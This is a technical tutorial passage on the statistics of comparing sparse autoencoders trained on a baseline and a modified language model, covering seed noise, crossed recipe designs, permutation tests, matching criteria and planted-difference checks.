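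On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents had a stability score of about 0.80, and TopK and BatchTopK scored highest of the seven architectures tested. These scores may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same measure to choose each architecture's settings. On GPT-2, however, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs. This conflict may be due to differences between the models, or to the many rarely active latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, which lowered the average. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the most frequently active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their matches, compared with 0.51 for the rarest, so an auditor should expect the most noise where a modification has added something rare.

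They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ latents per token, and that in each dictionary no two combinations of $k$ latents produce the same activation. With enough suitable data, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. But trained SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the theorem's guarantee uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is more than $10^{360}$ for $n = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 64$. The theorem shows that a sparse dictionary can be unique, but it doesn't guarantee that two trained SAEs will learn the same one.

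Some researchers don't consider disagreement between seeds a fault, because an SAE is only one useful way of dividing up a model's activity. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Their reply is even stronger in an audit, because an auditor who sees only one SAE per model can't tell two valid divisions of the same features from two different sets of features. Others worry that requiring stability would discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration, but not for claims about safety.

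Consistent latents can still be wrong. At a low L0, for example, every seed may learn the same mixture of features. A method might also find the same common features every time and always miss the rare ones. Conversely, on artificial data with 80 known features, SAEs with 160 latents scored 0.95 for recovering the features but only 0.77 for consistency, because the surplus latents varied from run to run. An auditor should therefore use consistency to estimate noise, and test separately whether the method can find the differences she cares about.

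### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the auditor combines every model with every recipe. She can build it in four steps:

1. Before training any SAE, she fixes the layer, the text, the similarity measure, its threshold and the number she will report.
2. She chooses two recipes that are likely to fail in different ways. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are a reasonable pair, because a weakened feature can fall below an absolute cutoff but keep its rank. A recipe can also include a tuning rule, such as "choose $k$ so that FVU is 0.2".
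3. She trains several SAEs for each combination, using a new seed for every run. The seed should determine both the initial weights and the order of the data.
4. She matches every pair of SAEs that share a recipe, both within each model and between the models.

Using the same seed to train an SAE on each model could hide a difference between the models, because the SAEs may match partly due to their shared starting weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B that explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

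The earlier formula for the extra disagreement between two architectures also works for two models. If $S$ again stands for an average sharing rate, $b$ for the baseline and $m$ for the modified model, the disagreement beyond seed noise under recipe $r$ is

$$G_r = \frac{S_{bb} + S_{mm}}{2} - S_{bm}$$

The difference $G_1 - G_2$ measures how much the result depends on the recipe. The same subtraction works for any number $Y$ read off a single dictionary. In the earlier notation, and leaving out seed noise,

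$$(Y_{m,1} - Y_{b,1}) - (Y_{m,2} - Y_{b,2}) = (\gamma_{m,1} - \gamma_{b,1}) - (\gamma_{m,2} - \gamma_{b,2})$$

The model effects and recipe effects cancel, so only the interaction remains.

### Two audits with the same BatchTopK result

In this invented example, two auditors each compare a baseline with a modified model, using five seeds for every combination:

| Audit | Recipe | Baseline seeds | Modified-model seeds | Between models | $G$ |
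|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ReLU with L1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| First | BatchTopK | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Second | ReLU with L1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Second | BatchTopK | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

With BatchTopK SAEs, about 39% of latents lack a match between the two models, but 28% lack one even between seeds of the same model, so only 11 percentage points need another explanation. With only one SAE per model, either auditor would probably have reported the full 39% as model-specific.

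Suppose that each $G$ has a standard error of 0.01, which the auditor can estimate by leaving out one training run at a time and recomputing $G$. The difference between two values of $G$ then has a standard error of about 0.014. In the first audit, the two recipes' values of $G$ differ by 0.01, which is less than one standard error, and both recipes show a clear difference between the models. The interaction is probably smaller than 0.04, though the auditor can't claim that it is zero.

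In the second audit, the recipes differ by 0.10, or seven standard errors. BatchTopK may have created a false difference, or the L1 penalty may have removed weak features that really do differ, so the auditor shouldn't conclude that the models are the same. To check, she could train a third recipe, or take the latents that only BatchTopK found and measure both models' activations along their directions, as latent scaling does. Until then, she should report a difference that depends on the recipe.

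A difference that appears under both recipes could still come from a fault they share, such as an L0 that is too low for one of the models. Similar recipes are more likely to share faults, so TopK and BatchTopK would be a poor pair for this test.

### The training run as the unit of analysis

Ten SAEs with 16,384 latents each give an auditor 163,840 latents and 45 pairs of dictionaries, but only ten independent training runs. If she treated the latents of one SAE as independent observations, she would calculate a standard error of only 0.004 for a sharing rate of 0.61. That calculation ignores the possibility that a run produces many dead latents, which would lower the sharing rate across thousands of latents at once.

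Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK SAEs with variational SAEs, which are designed to add random noise to the latents before selecting the active ones. They trained each version 13 times and treated each run as one data point. For each measure, they ran a permutation test, pooling the 26 values and repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups of 13. The p-value is the fraction of splits in which the groups differed by at least as much as the two versions did.

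With $n$ runs per version, the smallest p-value the test can give is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.33 with two runs per model, 0.10 with three, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five. An auditor with three seeds per model therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however different the models are. Baker and Li used 13 so they could reach five standard deviations, a much stricter threshold. To test $G$, an auditor can shuffle the model labels among the SAEs of one recipe and recompute $G$ each time.

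Their results also show that an unreported detail can easily become a confound. They changed six implementation details one at a time, including the initial length of the decoder directions and the distribution of the initial weights. Each change shifted at least one measure by more than seven times the spread between seeds. Projecting the decoder gradient, as *Gemma Scope* does, had a detectable effect in SAEs with a penalty on activation size but not in TopK SAEs without one. An auditor comparing two SAEs from different code libraries could easily miss a difference in one of these details.

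A difference can be much larger than seed noise and still be small. Two versions that differed only in gradient projection and initial weights explained 82.8% and 84.6% of the variance. Baker and Li put this 1.8-point difference at 16.5 times the seed spread, because explained variance hardly changed from seed to seed. Auditors should therefore report the size of a difference along with its p-value. The study compared recipes rather than models and used only a one-layer model, so its seed spread won't apply to an audit.

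### Claims about single latents

Auditors usually want to identify which latents the modification added. A sensible rule is to call a latent new only if it recurs in every other SAE trained on the modified model and appears in no SAE trained on the baseline.

A short calculation gives the number of false claims to expect. Suppose that a latent has nothing to do with the modification and has the same independent chance $q$ of recurring in any SAE from either model. With $n$ seeds per model, it passes the rule with probability

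$$q^{\,n-1}(1-q)^n$$

This is highest when $q = (n-1)/(2n-1)$. If every latent in a dictionary of 16,384 had this worst possible $q$, the average number of false claims would be:

| Seeds per model | Highest chance of passing | False claims among 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8% | 2,427 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 566 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 34 |

The real number should be lower, because many latents recur almost always or almost never. Also requiring a match under the second recipe would remove more false claims, but it would remove some true ones too, since two recipes can split the same feature differently.

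### What should count as a match

All of these calculations depend on the similarity measure, and a decoder cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP and matched latents across seeds by decoder cosine. He then removed a latent's contribution from the model's activations, did the same for its match in a separate run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original latent.

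Only 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed in the three settings. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed. The reason is visible in the difference between what two latents add at the layer itself, relative to the first latent's contribution:

$$1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The layer-level difference is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. This is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87, so two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't meet this standard even if they fire on exactly the same tokens. Predictions of the outcome from the layer-level difference were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images, although Li devised the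 prediction after seeing the main results. An auditor whose models share an activation space could use this difference to define a match more strictly.

Any threshold still treats matching as all or nothing, which works badly when one SAE splits a latent that the other keeps whole. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$ if its decoder direction has length one. Moving one unit of weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ of the other SAE costs

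$$c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk})$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the cosine between their activations over all tokens, the same quantity as $\rho$ above. The cost is 0 if the latents' activations are proportional and 2 if they never fire together. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much weight goes from each latent to each other latent. It has to use up all the weight in one dictionary and supply exactly the weight in the other. The method chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, plus a small term that spreads the weight out and makes the solution unique. The disagreement between the dictionaries is then

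$$D = \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk}$$

Suppose that the second SAE replaces a latent with two that have the same direction but fire on separate inputs, and that these carry 70% and 30% of the original energy. One-to-one matching would leave one of them unmatched, while the transport plan sends 70% of the weight to one and 30% to the other. The split still isn't free. The activation similarities are $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, so the total cost is

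$$0.7 \times 0.33 + 0.3 \times 0.90 \approx 0.50$$

or a quarter of the maximum. With decoder cosine as the similarity measure, the cost would be zero. An auditor who uses the activation version should therefore expect splitting to raise $D$, and needs the same baseline from seeds as with a sharing rate. The excess disagreement is $D_{bm} - (D_{bb} + D_{mm})/2$.

Suvorikova and colleagues derive confidence intervals for $D$ and for the fractions of weight that go to particular latents. The intervals account for the weights and costs being determined by the same documents. But they treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they describe how the result would change with other documents, not with other training runs. In an experiment they ran on a tiny language model, five SAEs disagreed by 0.026 more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The interval for this difference was 0.023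 to 0.030 when only the documents varied. An estimate based on variation between seeds gave 0.016 to 0.037, almost three times as wide. An auditor who reported only the narrower interval would greatly overstate her certainty about the models.

The method's intervals can also be too narrow when a few rare documents have a large effect, as may well happen with a rare behaviour. Energy weighting gives most of the weight to strong latents. In a model like GPT-2, where one direction carries about 97% of the variance, a few latents would probably dominate $D$ unless the auditor removed that direction first. The theory and experiments cover SAEs trained at the same place in one model. The activation cost depends only on when and how strongly latents fire, so it should extend to two models that read the same tokens, but this is untested.

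### Planting a known difference

An auditor can check whether her whole procedure works by applying it to a difference she created. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this for crosscoders, and the same approach would also suit separately trained SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* is a convenient starting point because all of its 16,384 features are known. Many form hierarchies, in which a specific feature occurs only when a more general one does, and the features range from very common to very rare.

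The auditor would copy this artificial model and change the copy in known ways. She could delete 50 features, add 50 new ones and weaken another 50 by a third. She would then run the full crossed design on the original and the copy, and count how many of the planted changes it finds and how many false ones it reports. A second copy with no changes would give the rate of false alarms. A third, with all activations doubled, would show whether her normalisation works.

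The auditor should plant changes in both common and rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Such an SAE can't have a separate latent for every feature, so an audit may find most of the changes to common features and almost none of the changes to rare ones. The auditor could then use this result to interpret a negative finding.

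Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well SAEs recover features, not how well they reveal differences, but their results suggest which recipes to try. They compared five architectures at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds each:

| Architecture | Result |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | best at recovering and detecting features, despite poor reconstruction |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | close to each other on all measures |
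| ReLU with L1 | best at recovering directions when feature strengths varied widely |
| Matching pursuit | best reconstruction, but poor at recovering and detecting features |

Matching pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the features less well. The best SAEs of any architecture detected features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the labelled features averaged 0.97. With a higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their feature but fired more often when it was absent.

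These rankings depend on the artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three. When frequencies varied, TopK recovered only 43% but was still the best of the four architectures tested. Its advantage didn't carry over to real activations from Gemma 2 2B. Both studies also assume that every feature is a single direction, which may not hold in a language model. Failing a planted-difference test is therefore strong evidence against an audit procedure, but passing is weaker evidence for it.

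### Random baselines

On real models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn very little. One version freezes the decoder at random directions, another freezes the encoder weights, and a "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The averages below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three seeds:

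| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but on concept detection in only 21 and on causal editing in only 20. Causal editing is the RAVEL test of changing one fact about a word while leaving others alone. Three seeds give little statistical power, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the SAEs were equally good. But the gaps are small enough that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

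An auditor can use the same controls by repeating her comparison with frozen, random decoders. If a measure still shows the same difference between the models, the difference may be real, because random directions can also detect a change in activations. But the result doesn't depend on learned features, so she has no reason to describe it as a feature gained or lost.

Li's output test separates trained from random SAEs much more clearly. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. When he kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Shuffling needs no extra training, so an auditor can always report how many matches would pass her rule by chance.

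### Cost and priorities

According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, with 500 million training tokens and at least 73,728 latents. At that rate, the main designs cost:

| Design | SAEs | GPU-hours | Smallest p-value per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe, two seeds per model | 4 | 48 | 0.33 |
| Two recipes, two seeds | 8 | 96 | 0.33 |
| Two recipes, three seeds | 12 | 144 | 0.10 |
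| Two recipes, five seeds | 20 | 240 | 0.008 |
| Two recipes, 13 seeds | 52 | 624 | 0.0000002 |

Tuning each SAE separately or training random baselines requires additional compute. A planted-difference test requires much less compute overall, because an SAE on *SynthSAEBench* trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Training twenty takes five to seven hours.

An auditor who can train only four SAEs should train two seeds per model with one recipe. Two recipes with one seed each would take the same compute, but if the results disagreed, she couldn't tell whether the recipe or the seed caused it. With two seeds per model, she can at least check whether every sharing rate between the models is lower than both rates within a model, and she should limit her claim to that recipe. With eight SAEs, she should add the second recipe, and after that more seeds. If she has to save compute on each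 run, a narrower dictionary is probably safer than fewer training tokens, because undertrained SAEs agree less from seed to seed. But narrower dictionaries mix more features, so she should first test the smaller width on planted differences.

A researcher can also work in two stages, first using one SAE per model to find candidate differences, then training SAEs with new seeds to test only those candidates. The first SAEs can't confirm a candidate, because the researcher chose it for looking different in them. Baker and Li similarly chose one of their settings in pilot runs that they kept separate from the 13 test seeds.
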